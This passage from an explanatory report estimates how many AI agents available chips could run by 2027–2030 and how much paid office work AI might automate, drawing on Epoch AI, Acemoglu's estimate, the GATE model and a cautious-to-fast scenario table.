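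In a more detailed analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The formula above gives about 17 to 170 million for the same date if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Capacity may grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, because newer systems have improved in memory and communication as well as speed.

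Some forecasts assume that each agent will do far more thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that one company would run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. With the smaller model in the table, that would take about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The forecast assumed that specialised chips and much better algorithms would close the gap.

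Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues against the common assumption that a company will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same chips. Most data centre compute serves paying customers, and the profit from them has to pay for training and experiments. A developer therefore can't sell agents at the cost of hardware for long, and any chip running an internal AI researcher earns nothing from customers.

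If models like the smaller one are good enough, the supply of chips is unlikely to prevent agents from doing a large share of office work by 2030. If the work requires models ten times as large, there could be fewer agents than workers in the United States, and companies would reserve them for the most valuable tasks.

### From ability to adoption

Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five told Epoch AI that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. Neither figure measures how much work has moved from people to AI, since a person who delegates one email a week counts the same as one who delegates whole projects.

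Job losses are smaller so far. US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. By comparison, US employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month for all reasons. The count misses cuts at companies that don't mention AI, and it includes some that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway ("AI-washing"). Fitting AI into a company's existing processes has also proved hard and expensive, which slows adoption, according to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026).

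A company may also keep its staff and change what they do. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly on tests like GDPval, office workers would shift to planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have with coding agents. Checking then limits how much each person can do. If AI takes over 80% of the hours in a job and the other 20% stay the same, each worker can do at most five times as much.

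### What divides the economic forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low estimates in 2024. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of each one by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. His inputs came from studies of computer vision and early chatbots, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. But even if AI could do every office task, the total would still be small if companies found few of those tasks profitable to automate.

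GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, gives far higher growth. In GATE, investment buys compute, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Its default settings produce growth faster than any large economy has ever sustained. Epoch AI offers the model as a way to explore assumptions. Its most important assumption is that AI eventually learns to do nearly everything, including physical work.

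Without robots, there is a limit to how much AI can raise output. Suppose that people do 35% of the world's paid work at a computer, that AI takes over all of it, and that all the displaced workers move into the other 65%. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise by at most 54%. Spread over four years, that would be extraordinary growth of about 11% a year, but it would then stop. Output could rise further if cheap office work could replace some physical work, for example by planning deliveries better. It would rise less if displaced workers took years to find new jobs.

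The same 35% can serve as the starting point for an estimate of how much work AI could automate by 2030. The other percentages in the table are assumptions too, chosen to span the evidence on each hurdle:

| Step | Cautious | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that people do at a computer | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Share of it that AI can do to a professional's standard | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of that where AI is cheaper, including checking | 50% | 75% | 90% |
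| Share of that which employers have handed over by 2030 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all paid work automated | 1.4% | 7% | 23% |
| Current pay for that work | $0.8 trillion a year | $4.4 trillion a year | $14 trillion a year |

Adoption varies the most, by a factor of four between the cautious and fast cases, while each of the two steps before it varies by a factor of about two. The total could therefore stay fairly low even with better models if companies are slow to reorganise. The steps aren't fully independent, because employers will adopt AI faster if it is much better and cheaper than their staff.

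The last row, based on worldwide pay of $60 trillion a year, also helps show how far compute can grow. On the high path to 2030, with spending on compute tripling every year, a single developer would need revenue of about $5.5 trillion a year, more than the pay for all the work automated in the middle case. Even in the fast case, the developer would have to collect about 40% of the wages that AI replaced, while competition cut prices 13-fold a year. AI companies can also earn money from consumers and by helping people who keep their jobs, but growth in compute on that scale would be hard to pay for unless employers automated work very quickly.
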